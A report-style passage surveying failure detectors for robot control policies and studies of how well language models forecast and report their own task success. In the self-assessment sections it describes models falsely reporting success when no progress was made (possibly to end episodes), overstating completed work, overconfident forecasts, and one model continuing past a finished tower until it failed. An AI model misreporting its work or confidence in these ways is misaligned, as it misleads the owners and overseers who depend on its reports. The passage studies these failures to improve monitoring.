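| Novelty of camera images | 0.874 | 0.661 |

The novelty detectors do almost as well as the probes on familiar tasks but lose most of their accuracy on held-out tasks, which supports the objection in *VLA-FAIL*.

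The progress probe's score partly measures elapsed time, because it rises in any run that lasts longer than usual. This can make a detector seem more accurate than it is. *SAFE* notes that the LIBERO simulator stops successful runs early and lets failed ones continue to the time limit, so a detector that only counted seconds would look perfect. *SAFE* therefore cuts all runs of a task to the same length. Bhardwaj and colleagues did not test a plain timer, but when they computed the same score from the activations of three networks that had not learned to control a robot, the AUROC fell from 0.93 to between 0.61 and 0.88. The policy's activations therefore contribute information beyond elapsed time.

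On a real Franka arm, the progress probe's AUROC for telling good moments from bad ones was 0.78 on tasks the probe had trained on and 0.81 on tasks it had not, though the policy had again practised all six tasks. Each task had only 20 runs, and the results for single tasks are unreliable. On pouring coffee beans, for example, the AUROC was 0.26 when the probe had trained on that task and 0.84 when it had not.

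An ordinary AUROC also counts alarms that come after the failure as correct. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) count only alarms at or before the moment of failure. An AI model marked these moments on video for about one cent per failed run. They train their probe only on the part of each failed run before that moment, so that it learns what leads to a failure instead of what a failed run looks like.

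The early-detection score is the average share of failures caught in time across false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A perfect detector scores 100, and one that catches failures in time at the same rate as it raises false alarms on successes scores 20.

| Test | New probe, familiar | New probe, held-out | SAFE recurrent, familiar | SAFE recurrent, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, long tasks, π0.5 | 75.1 | 47.9 | 75.5 | 34.9 |
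| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 67.9 | 40.2 | 64.6 | 40.4 |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 67.8 | 39.0 | 62.5 | 30.1 |
| Real arm, new tasks | 47.6 | 25.8 | 44.5 | 25.1 |

In LIBERO-X, a larger simulated benchmark, a new skill is a whole type of action the probe never trained on, such as pushing buttons. The new probe has a clear lead there on new skills but no lead on new tasks. Both probes lose much of their early detection on held-out tasks. On the real arm, which made 399 runs of eight tasks, a score of 25.8 is only a little above 20. That arm's policy, too, had practised every task.

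### Comparing slightly altered copies

Another way to detect trouble is to alter the network slightly and see whether it still chooses the same movement. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, make four copies of π0.5 and, in each copy, add small random changes to some of the numbers learned in training. The original and the copies each propose the next movements, but the robot carries out only the original's. The failure score is the variance among the five proposals, averaged over the five most recent rounds.

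If training has prepared the network well for a situation, small changes to the network should hardly affect the movement it proposes. If the proposed movements vary widely, the network probably lacks relevant experience, so the score estimates epistemic uncertainty. Running the unaltered network several times with different random noise would take less computation, but there may be several good ways to pick up a cup, and this test mainly measures the variation among them.

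Lee and Har tested the detector on 6,000 simulated runs in which they had moved the objects, changed the surroundings or altered the objects' appearance. Its average AUROC was 0.866, compared with 0.814 for the random-noise test. It ranged from 0.961 in one set of tasks with moved objects to 0.640 in another, where the policy succeeded 21% of the time. In one failure that the detector caught in time, the robot picked up a bowl correctly and then put it where the plate had been during training.

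For long tasks, the AUROC was 0.892 in the original scenes with one altered copy, and 0.852 to 0.878 in the changed scenes with four altered copies. The drop is small, but the changed scenes still involved familiar tasks, which are an easier test than new ones.

The researchers set the alarm threshold to allow false alarms in about 5% of successful runs in the original scenes. In the changed scenes, the balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes with no false alarm) was 0.76. In failed runs, the alarm came 56% of the way through on average.

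Lee and Har also trained a real arm to put a green cup in a box and tested it with a black one. Over 50 runs, their failure detector had an AUROC of 0.862, and its alarm came about halfway through a run on average. A novelty detector had a higher AUROC, 0.948, perhaps because the runs that looked unfamiliar in this one task also tended to be the ones that failed.

The method needs no failures for training, but someone has to choose how strongly to alter the copies. The best setting in simulation was 0.6, but on the real arm even 0.3 lowered the AUROC to 0.40, which is worse than guessing. The researchers chose 0.1 after 30 trial runs with the green cup, ten of which failed. The method therefore did depend on recorded failures in practice, though far fewer than *SAFE* used.

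### Using the policy's own action probabilities

Some models, such as the open-source OpenVLA, assign probabilities to their movements. At each step, OpenVLA chooses values for seven quantities: three directions of motion, three rotations and the gripper. It divides the range of each quantity into 256 options and gives every option a probability. Entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, is high when the probability is spread over many options.

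*Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the average entropy over a run is a poor sign of failure. On long LIBERO tasks its AUROC was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing, because in many failed runs the robot is uncertain only briefly, near the mistake. Suppose the entropy in a failed run of 400 steps is 1.0, except for 20 steps in which it rises to 3.0. The average is 1.1, so a successful run with a steady entropy of 1.2 looks riskier.

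The single highest entropy value does not work either, because successful runs also have very short, harmless spikes. Tang and colleagues instead average the entropy over a sliding window and use the highest average. With a window of 70 steps, about 3.5 seconds, the AUROC on long tasks rose to 0.699. Giving more weight to moments when the arm reverses direction, a sign of shaking, raised it to 0.738 with a slightly shorter window. Tuning the window and all the weights to the task set, including one weight for each of the seven quantities, raised it to 0.838. The gripper's weight was always among the highest.

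These adjustments transfer less well to long tasks than to other kinds. When the researchers tuned the method only on tasks about spatial relations, it scored 0.780 on tasks with different objects and 0.819 on tasks with different goals, about the same as when it was tuned for those tasks. On long tasks it scored 0.715, compared with 0.838 when it was tuned for them.

With a fixed threshold, the tuned method classified 74% of the long runs correctly, while guessing "success" every time would be right for about 54%. Tang and colleagues scored complete runs, so they don't report how early the method could warn of a failure. The window could delay a live alarm, since a brief spike takes time to raise the average. The method cannot monitor π0.5, which doesn't produce the probabilities the method uses.

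### Training confidence on task outcomes

Huang and colleagues estimate π0.5's success from a measure of familiarity and a record of outcomes. To measure familiarity, they assign a random row of +1s and −1s to every moment in the successful demonstrations, then train a small network to predict each row from the policy's activations. If a situation occurs n times, the best prediction is the average of its n random rows, and the numbers in that average have a mean square of 1/n. The mean square is 1 for a situation that occurs once and 0.01 for one that occurs 100 times, so a large value indicates an unfamiliar situation. The network also receives the time step, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign afterwards.

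In a second stage, Huang and colleagues use labelled successes and failures to convert the familiarity score into a probability of success. The AUROC of 0.876 reported earlier is for familiar tasks. For changed versions of LIBERO, they repeated the second stage with labelled runs from each new version. The resulting Brier scores were low, at 0.025 and 0.041, but a robot that has just arrived in a new kitchen has no labelled runs from it.

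On a real arm, the estimates did worse than a constant forecast. The arm put a cup on a table in 48 of 50 runs, put a toy duck in a cooker in 43 of 53, and folded a towel in 24 of 48. The estimates had Brier scores of 0.053, 0.155 and 0.271, while forecasting each task's actual success rate on every run would have scored 0.038, 0.153 and 0.250. The comparison is a little unfair because nobody knows the exact rate beforehand, but it gives no sign that the detector could distinguish successful runs from failed ones on these tasks.

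Huang and colleagues also tested whether the estimates help to decide when to call for assistance. In 300 simulated runs, a more capable policy could briefly take over. Without help, 88.7% of the runs succeeded. Success rose to 94.7% when the 10% of runs that looked riskiest received help, but only to 89.7% when about as many runs received help at random. A timer that called for help at a fixed moment reached 91.0% with help in 9% of runs. When more help was available, the timer did better than the risk estimates, with 94.0% success when 27% of runs received help, compared with 92.0% for the estimates when 30% did. The researchers selected the risky runs from complete recordings, so a robot that must decide during the task might do less well.

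In *CalVLA*, Godwin (2026) retrains the policy itself, OpenVLA, to assign higher probabilities to its chosen movements in successful runs than at a similar point in failed runs of the same task. On 100 starting positions outside the training set, the AUROC rose from 0.45 to 0.74. These positions came from the same ten tasks, so the result does not show whether the method works on new tasks. Godwin did not set an alarm threshold, so there is no false-alarm rate.

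The retraining may also have made the policy slightly worse. The policy succeeded on 58 of the 100 positions before retraining and on an average of 55 afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. A simple probe on the unchanged policy reached an AUROC of 0.64, and the test was too small to show that retraining is better than this. Since the probe cannot affect the robot's movements, it is the safer choice until larger tests are available.

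### Setting the alarm threshold

A failure detector outputs a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the robot calls a person. A lower threshold catches more failures but also interrupts more runs that would have succeeded.

Suppose a robot fails at 20 of 100 loads of dishes. As in the earlier example, each failure takes 10 minutes of the owner's time, and responding to an alarm takes 3. Assume for now that the owner always arrives in time to prevent the failure.

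| Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms | Owner's time, 10-minute failures | Owner's time, 60-minute failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 18 of 20 | 32 of 80 | 170 minutes | 270 minutes |
| Medium | 15 of 20 | 12 of 80 | 131 minutes | 381 minutes |
| High | 10 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 142 minutes | 642 minutes |

The medium threshold is best when a failure wastes 10 minutes. If it wastes an hour, perhaps because someone has to pick a broken glass out of the machine, the low threshold is best, even though nearly two thirds of its alarms are false.

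How far an owner can trust an alarm also depends on how often the robot fails. Podolinsky and colleagues use Bayes' rule to calculate this:

share of alarms that are real = (failure rate × share of failures caught) / (failure rate × share of failures caught + success rate × false-alarm rate)

With the high threshold, 10 of 14 alarms (71%) are real. If a better robot fails at only 5 of 100 loads and the detector stays the same, the share falls to 34%. Improving the policy can therefore make each alarm less likely to be real.

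Many detectors set their alarm threshold by conformal prediction, which uses scores from past successful runs to limit false alarms. Podolinsky and colleagues also require the detector to catch a minimum share of failures in time, and their method reports when no threshold can meet both targets. They tested it on 14 splits of the LIBERO-X tasks into familiar and held-out tasks. Depending on the targets, it found no suitable threshold for four to seven of the splits. When it found one, it always met both targets on familiar tasks. On held-out tasks, it met the false-alarm limit in 40–86% of cases and the early-detection minimum in 57–90%. The standard methods met their false-alarm limits on held-out tasks in at most 21% of cases.

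Their method also guarantees that a minimum share of its alarms on familiar tasks are real. That minimum was between 58% and 71%, which is a modest assurance because about 58% of all runs in this benchmark failed. On the real arm, the researchers had only 12 to 14 successful runs to set each threshold, too few to guarantee useful targets.

### Learning from the past and warning in time

All these detectors depend on earlier runs. *SAFE* and Podolinsky and colleagues' probe learn from failures and successes, and the progress probe learns from successes alone. Lee and Har's copies depend on the demonstrations that trained the policy, and their threshold comes from past successes. A detector that learns from failures may miss a kind of failure that nobody has recorded. Recording more failures is expensive, and Godwin notes that failed attempts on a physical robot can damage hardware or create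 hazards. A detector that learns only from successes doesn't need recorded failures, but it can miss a failure that looks almost like a success. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest this as a reason for their poor result with coffee beans, because the robot can spill some while moving normally and the spill fills only a small part of the image.

Even a correct alarm may come too late. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how many failures each detector had caught by successive points in a run, with thresholds that allowed false alarms in 5% of successful runs:

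| Detector | First quarter | Halfway | Three quarters | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| SAFE, moments scored separately | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| SAFE, recurrent | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |

At the halfway point, the best of these detectors had caught little more than a third of the failures. The figures count every alarm, so some of the later ones may have come after the mistake.

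Real failures can happen within seconds. On Podolinsky and colleagues' arm, more than half of the failures were bad grasps, which occurred on average 4.7 seconds after the start. An alarm two seconds before such a failure might help an operator with a hand on the stop button, but not an owner in the next room. The robot therefore has to stop itself before calling for help. In a demonstration by Podolinsky and colleagues, a robot was about to miss a toy mushroom when their system paused the policy, moved the wrist camera towards the mushroom and resumed the policy. The grasp succeeded, but they did not measure how often such corrections work.

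## How accurate are the self-assessments of the AI models that now control robots?

When a general-purpose language model controls a robot, a person can ask the model how likely it is to succeed, without attaching a separate failure detector. In November 2026, language models held the first two places in an index of robot policies, ahead of every system built specifically for robots, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). But they still fail often. On 16 tasks with a real two-armed robot, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had an average success rate of 41.2%, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, as the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026).

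A model's chances of success also depend on how engineers connect it to the robot. Anthropic found that models mostly fail when they control the joints directly, but can complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller. To estimate its chances, a model therefore has to assess the whole system, including parts it did not learn about in training.

### Before, during and after a household task

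*EmbodiedMonitor*, the simulated test described earlier, covers all three stages of a task. Yang and colleagues gave eight models the same 100 tasks, which ranged from simple gestures to multi-part chores, such as washing one's face and then eating bread. At each turn, a model receives one image from the agent's viewpoint and a written record of the visible objects. It reports on the state of the task and then chooses one of 42 actions, such as walking to an object or picking it up. The longest tasks allow 15 turns.

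The simulator sometimes interferes, so that a model cannot assume every action works. A door stays shut, the agent drops what it is holding, or it stops short of its destination. The model gets no error message and has to detect the problem from the next image or object record. About half the runs included at least one such disturbance.

Before and during the task, the model predicts which requirements it will have met by the end and gives the probability that its list is exactly right. Afterwards, it estimates which ones it met and again gives a probability that the list is exactly right. If it predicts that it will wash its face and eat the bread but only washes its face, the prediction counts as wrong.

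The best model, GPT-6.1 Terra, completed 59% of the tasks, and 65.5% of its forecasts during the task were right. The weakest, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, completed 33%, and 41% of its forecasts were right. Always predicting complete success would have been right 59% of the time for Terra and 33% for DeepSeek, so their actual forecasts were only 6.5 and 8 percentage points more accurate.

Before the first action, the models typically predicted that they would meet nearly all the requirements. During the task, they lowered their forecasts towards the actual outcome. All eight models assessed themselves more accurately after the task than before it, although they still overestimated what they had achieved. From one turn to the next, they revised only 12.5% of their forecasts, and 91% of the unrevised ones still predicted complete success. When a model did revise a forecast, accuracy improved by 36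 to 59 points on average, depending on the model.

The models' judgments about the current state of the task became less accurate as the task went on. Early in a task, "nothing done yet" is usually correct, but later the agent has met some requirements and not others, and may have undone one it had met. In the last third of the task, all eight models overestimated how much they had completed, by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points, and all were more confident than their accuracy justified. Gemini 3.8 Flash's average confidence in its progress reports stayed between 96% and 97% throughout, while about 80% of those reports were right. The other seven became less confident late in the task, but their accuracy fell by more than their confidence did.

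The next table shows the calibration error, in percentage points, of the models' judgments about the final outcome. It also shows the AUROC, which here measures how well a model's confidence separates its correct judgments from its wrong ones.

| Model | Error before | Error during | Error after | AUROC before | AUROC during | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 14.4 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
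| GPT-6.1 Sol | 34.5 | 27.1 | 19.0 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.3 | 34.8 | 27.0 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 26.1 | 15.4 | 9.2 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 33.6 | 18.7 | 13.0 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 49.2 | 44.5 | 33.1 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 55.2 | 43.5 | 35.4 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 40.1 | 33.0 | 22.1 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

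The stated probabilities are inaccurate but still informative. DeepSeek's forecasts before the task had the largest calibration error, at 55 points, but also the second-highest AUROC. A robot's owner could use these forecasts to decide which tasks to check first, even though a forecast of "95%" could not be taken literally.

### Mistaking an action for progress

Some of the overconfidence starts when the models judge single steps. They recognised real progress fairly well, but they often reported progress when nothing relevant had changed. In the bread task, one model ate an eggplant, inferred that it had eaten the bread, and reported progress with 96% confidence. In another run, the simulator made the agent drop its bread. The model inferred from the empty hand that it had finished eating and reported progress with 88% confidence, although the bread was visible on the floor.

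In 71% of Luna's false progress reports and 67% of DeepSeek's, the model had acted on the wrong object. In more than half of Terra's, it had acted on the right object but had not met a condition of the task, such as closing the door before sitting down. These shares are approximate because Yang and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the eight tested models, to sort the errors.

The models also missed setbacks. DeepSeek picked up a mop and correctly reported progress with 99% confidence. When the simulator then made it drop the mop, it reported no change, again with 99% confidence. It detected that the mopping had failed but not that it no longer held the mop.

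Errors in progress reports carry over into the models' forecasts of the outcome. After a false progress report, the models became more confident in forecasts they left unchanged, although the increase was smaller than after a true report. When they revised a forecast along with a false report, the predicted share of completed requirements rose by 30.6 points on average, and the forecast's accuracy fell by 27.3 points. A dishwashing robot that counts a toppled plate as racked may therefore become surer that it will finish the load.

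### Recognising that the task is finished

A robot also has to notice when it has finished a task, stop, and say so. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduced VIGIL, a test that scores a model's work on a task separately from its report of the result. The test contains 1,000 simulated household episodes in which a model has to find objects, operate them, move them or report their state. The model sees only camera images and is not told whether its actions worked. It must end each episode with a report such as "success", "fail", "on" or "open".

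The first score is the share of episodes that end with the room in the required state. The second is the share in which the model also ends the episode with a matching report. The table gives both scores for four of the models. Its last two columns show how many of the finished tasks each model reported correctly and how many of all episodes ended in a false report.

| Model | Finished | Finished and correctly reported | Correct reports, share of finished tasks | False reports, share of all episodes |
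|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 98% | 24.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 92% | 37.2% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | 44% | at most 16.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 84% | 69.9% |

Doubao and InternVL finished almost the same number of tasks, but their overall scores differ by 19.7 points. InternVL rarely made false reports. Its main problem was running out of steps without reporting anything, which happened in 66.1% of its episodes, including 201 of the 399 in which it had reached the goal. After reaching the goal, InternVL mostly kept moving around, which Chen and colleagues call post-attainment drift.

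Drift in simulation usually makes only the model's report wrong, but on a physical robot it can also ruin the result. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) follows an October 2026 preview in which the company tested models on physical robot arms. One model in that preview finished building its tower, then kept adjusting it until the task failed.

Claude Sonnet 4 had the opposite problem. It often reported a result that did not match the state of the room, which Chen and colleagues call unsupported commitment. For each of the ten models the researchers analysed in detail, 65% to 88% of false success reports came when the agent had made no progress towards the goal. The model may have misjudged the situation, or it may have used the report to end the episode. VIGIL cannot distinguish between these explanations.

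A robot's owner mainly needs to know how often its reports are true. Among the reports that VIGIL scored as correct or false, about 70% of Gemini's were correct, compared with 50% of Doubao's and 23% of Claude Sonnet 4's. The gap between a model's two main scores can be small even when most of its reports are false, as with Claude Sonnet 4's gap of 4.1 points, because a model that finishes few tasks has few chances to leave a finished one unreported.

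The models made some errors even when they only had to report whether a visible object was on or off, or open or closed. In the group of episodes that tested this, Gemini 3.1 Pro was correct 90.4% of the time, GPT-5.4 72.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 45.6%.

A model might also report wrongly because it hasn't detected that an action failed. To test this, Chen and colleagues gave the model two signals after each action, similar to those a physical robot can get from its sensors. One showed whether the model was too far from an object to use it, and the other showed whether something had blocked its path. Neither showed whether the task was complete.

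| Model | Change in finished tasks | Change in finished and correctly reported tasks | Change in false reports | Change in episodes without a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +13.9 | +13.0 | −9.2 | −4.6 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | +12.1 | +12.6 | −4.6 | −8.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | +4.5 | +2.3 | −3.6 | +3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.7 | +0.9 | −23.0 | +8.5 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | −0.6 | +1.5 | −4.0 | +0.7 |

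The signals about actions helped Gemini and Doubao finish more tasks, and these models reported nearly all the additional successes. Claude Sonnet 4 worked longer before reporting and made far fewer false reports, but it finished hardly any more tasks and ran out of steps more often. InternVL ran into obstacles 7.4 times per episode instead of 11.9 but still failed to report, so better information about actions does not teach a model when to stop.

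### Evidence from software tasks

Researchers have studied self-assessment in more detail on programming tasks, because a computer can run hundreds of attempts and check each one automatically. Programming agents don't have to handle physical objects, so the figures don't carry over directly to robots. But the same general-purpose models write programs and control robots, and many of the errors are similar.

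In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 100 tasks that require substantial changes to existing software. One copy of a model did the work, and another copy estimated the chance of success before the work, during it, or after reading the finished changes. In a further version, the researchers told the reviewing copy to search for bugs before giving its estimate.

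| Model | Actual success | Forecast before | Estimate after ordinary review | Estimate after bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Gemini's forecasts were close to 99% for every task, so they could not help anyone choose between tasks. Reading the finished work did not clearly help the models recognise failures. The AUROC was 0.53 to 0.64 before the work and 0.51 to 0.58 after an ordinary review. With only 100 tasks, that difference could be due to chance.

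Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a task to 17% at three quarters. The drop was larger on tasks that succeeded (46 points) than on those that failed (38 points). A forecast can therefore move towards the average success rate without helping to predict which tasks will fail. The revisions in *EmbodiedMonitor* are better evidence of self-monitoring, because they made the forecasts for individual tasks more accurate.

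The bug search sometimes revealed a real problem. In one task, the agent had to make a library's search system return an additional identifier. An ordinary reviewer found the one-line change plausible and gave it an 85% chance of working. A reviewer that searched for bugs noticed that a later part of the program would leave out the identifier, and gave the change a 25% chance. The change did fail. On average, the bug search reduced Claude's calibration error from 37 to 24 points and GPT's from 42 to 30. It also cost more than twice as much, at 52 cents per task compared with 23.

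However, the bug search lowered GPT's estimates by about the same amount on successful and failed tasks. Platt calibration, the standard correction described earlier, would have reduced GPT's calibration error to one point without a bug search. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more on the failed tasks, which suggests that these two models had found real faults, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

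In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had ten models attempt 499 programming tasks and estimate their own chance of success after every action, such as reading a file or running a test. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. At first, their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to complete, which improved discrimination, or how well their estimates separated successes from failures. Later, their confidence also rose on tasks they went on to fail, and discrimination fell below its starting level. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten models, became substantially less overconfident.

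The estimates in Kaddour and colleagues' study fell during the work, while those of the Sonnet models rose. The tasks and models differed, but so did the source of the estimates. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, a separate copy of the model read a record of the half-finished work, while the Sonnet models judged their own work as they did it. A separate copy may have more reason to doubt the work than a model carrying out its own plan.

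### Larger and newer models

A household robot may have to run a small model on its own computer, to save money or keep working without an internet connection. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared two such models with GLM-5.2, a much larger one. The models had to complete computer tasks, such as configuring a server, by typing commands. They forecast their chances of success from the task description alone. Each average forecast below is the model's actual success rate plus its reported overconfidence.

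| Model | Easier set: success | Easier set: forecast | Harder set: success | Harder set: forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B (small) | 42% | 80% | 22% | 63% |
| Tmax-9B (small) | 55% | 77% | 32% | 56% |
| GLM-5.2 (large) | 73% | 86% | 62% | 77% |

The three models were overconfident by 38, 22 and 13 points on the easier set, and by 41, 24 and 15 on the harder one. Their forecasts on the easier set were similar, and GLM-5.2, the large model, was less overconfident there mainly because it succeeded more often. On one task, Qwen and GLM-5.2 both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none.

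GLM-5.2's Brier score on the easier set was 0.21. It would have scored 0.20 by forecasting its actual success rate of 73% for every task, so its forecasts were no better than a constant forecast like Robot A's. The small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40, clearly worse than the score of about 0.25 they would have got by always forecasting their own success rates. As with the robot arm in the previous section, the comparison slightly favours the constant forecasts.

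The large model, GLM, had a clearer advantage in recognising success afterwards. Suvarna and colleagues had Qwen make 32 attempts at each task, then asked each model to pick the attempt most likely to have worked. On the easier set, picking at random would succeed 42% of the time and picking perfectly would succeed 85% of the time. The small models' picks succeeded 54% and 55% of the time, and GLM's succeeded 65% of the time. On one task, Qwen rated 31 of its 32 attempts as successful when only one was. Its forecast before starting had been 18%, much closer to the actual rate of about 3%.

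More capable models do not always assess themselves more accurately. Barkan and colleagues asked models from three families to forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks, and every model overestimated its success rate. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, the models that performed better tended to judge themselves better, but they were not always the top models of their families. Terra did better than Sol at both the tasks and the self-assessments, and Claude Haiku did better than Claude Sonnet at both. In OpenAI's previous generation, GPT-5.6, Sol was the most capable model and Terra the mid-tier one, according to DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*.

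Many of the tested models already have successors. GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have all come out since GPT-5.2 Codex and GPT-5.4. GLM-5.3 was available by September 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) included it in a comparison. *EmbodiedMonitor* is the best guide to current models because it includes Claude Sonnet 5.5, whereas Chen and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4. However, *EmbodiedMonitor* does not include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which Playground credits with the recent acceleration in robot control.

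Newer models may be less overconfident without being any better at assessing themselves. Suppose GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both forecast an 80% chance of success on each of the 16 robot tasks mentioned at the start of this section. GPT-6 Astra, with a success rate of 19.6%, would be overconfident by about 60 points, while GPT-6.2 Astra, with a rate of 41.2%, would be overconfident by about 39. A test of self-assessment therefore also has to measure discrimination, meaning how well a model's forecasts separate the tasks it will complete from those it will fail. Otherwise, improvement at the tasks could be mistaken for improvement in self-assessment.

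### Learning from outcomes

The easiest way to use past outcomes is to correct the stated probabilities without changing the model. Yang and colleagues fitted a correction curve for each model in *EmbodiedMonitor* and tested it on tasks not used for fitting. The correction reduced calibration errors in forecasts made before the task from 14–55 points to 7–13 points.

The correction cannot make a model's confidence distinguish right judgments from wrong ones if it did not already do so. When Gemini 3.8 Flash judged whether its last action had made progress, the correction reduced its calibration error from 20.4 points to 0.03, but all the corrected probabilities fell into a single bin near its average accuracy. Within individual runs, its original confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance at identifying the wrong judgments.

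A model can also learn from experience that stays in its working text. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine programming jobs, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose the jobs so that each model could do about half of them. After each job it accepted, the model found out whether it had succeeded.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted most jobs at first, but by the fifth offer it accepted only about half, and its profits rose. Its AUROC did not improve, meaning it was no better at distinguishing jobs it could do from jobs it would fail. It earned more because it became more cautious, which let it use the ability it already had to tell them apart. Suppose a model gains $1 for each success and loses $1 for each failure, and can do five of the ten jobs it is offered. If it accepts them all, it earns nothing. If it declines four, three of which it would have failed,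 it succeeds at four and fails at two, for a profit of $2.

GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero. The models that became more cautious still gave estimates above 50% on average, despite having failed about half of the time. Their decisions were roughly sensible given their estimates, so the poor decisions came mainly from inaccurate estimates. A robot that keeps a record of its failures may therefore become more careful about accepting chores, but the record alone is unlikely to make its estimates accurate.

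Training can change the assessment more deeply, as Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) found in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*. They studied six small models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, using mathematics and science questions. Each model first attempted every question five times. The researchers then trained it to decide, before answering, whether to solve a question itself or pass it to a stronger system. Prompts alone had not produced reliable decisions.

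The simplest training method, which showed the model the correct decision for each question, often damaged the ability the model was supposed to assess. Qwen3-1.7B kept only 10.5% of its performance in mathematics. With reinforcement learning, the models kept almost all their problem-solving ability on average. In this method, the model wrote out its reasoning and a decision, and received a reward of +1 if the decision matched the model's record and −1 if it did not.

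Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues measured the decisions with macro F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to both choices, so a model cannot do well by always choosing the same one. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 0.51 to 0.80 in mathematics and from 0.42 to 0.64 in science. In mathematics, 87.8% of its decisions were correct. Always trying would have been correct about 82% of the time, because the model could solve roughly that share of the questions, so the gain over always trying was about 6 percentage points. A version that learned from a stronger model's explanations chose correctly only 79.0% of the time, which is worse than always trying.

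To train a household robot in the same way, engineers would need repeated attempts at many chores. A simulator could provide these quickly, but the robot would then learn how well it performs in the simulator rather than in a real kitchen. Five real attempts at every chore would take much longer, and the robot would break some objects, such as glasses.

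## What happens to a robot's self-estimate when the task or the place is new?

A robot estimates its own capabilities from earlier tasks, so people can trust the estimate only when new tasks resemble the earlier ones. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" when the conditions a system faces differ from those it was trained or tested in.

Suppose a robot loads dishes correctly 95% of the time in good light and 60% of the time in dim light. If 90% of its past loads were in good light, its past success rate is 91.5%. In a new home where only 20% of loads are in good light, the true rate is 67%, so if the robot still forecasts 91.5%, it is overconfident by about 25 points. A robot with a separate record for each kind of light could work out the new rate, because only the mix of situations has changed. But if the new dishwasher has the locking rack from the earlier example, the 95% rate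 no longer applies, even in good light.

Conditions can also shift after the robot has started. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a simulated robustness test, includes 20 mid-run changes, among them moved objects, new obstacles, camera faults and delays. A forecast made before the robot starts can be right about the initial conditions and still miss all of these changes.

A robot may face a new place, a new object or task, or a new combination of familiar skills. RoboCasa365, a simulated kitchen benchmark, lets researchers test these separately. The *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) describes language-model agents working in ten kitchens whose layouts, fixtures and objects are absent from the training kitchens. Of the 50 target tasks, 18 need a single skill, such as opening a drawer. Another 16 chain several subtasks in ways shown in the training demonstrations, and the remaining 16 chain them in ways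 not shown there.

### A new place

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis had nine language models control a simulated humanoid. Each model practised every task in five scenes, kept the notes and programs it wrote, and then worked in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. Every model walked the robot to its destination in every navigation episode. In 90 attempts at the dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and in 90 attempts at the laundry, no item ended up in the washing machine.

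The rooms were equally new for walking and for laundry, so the difference in success rates must come from the tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, but a forecast of 61% would be far too low for walking and far too high for laundry.

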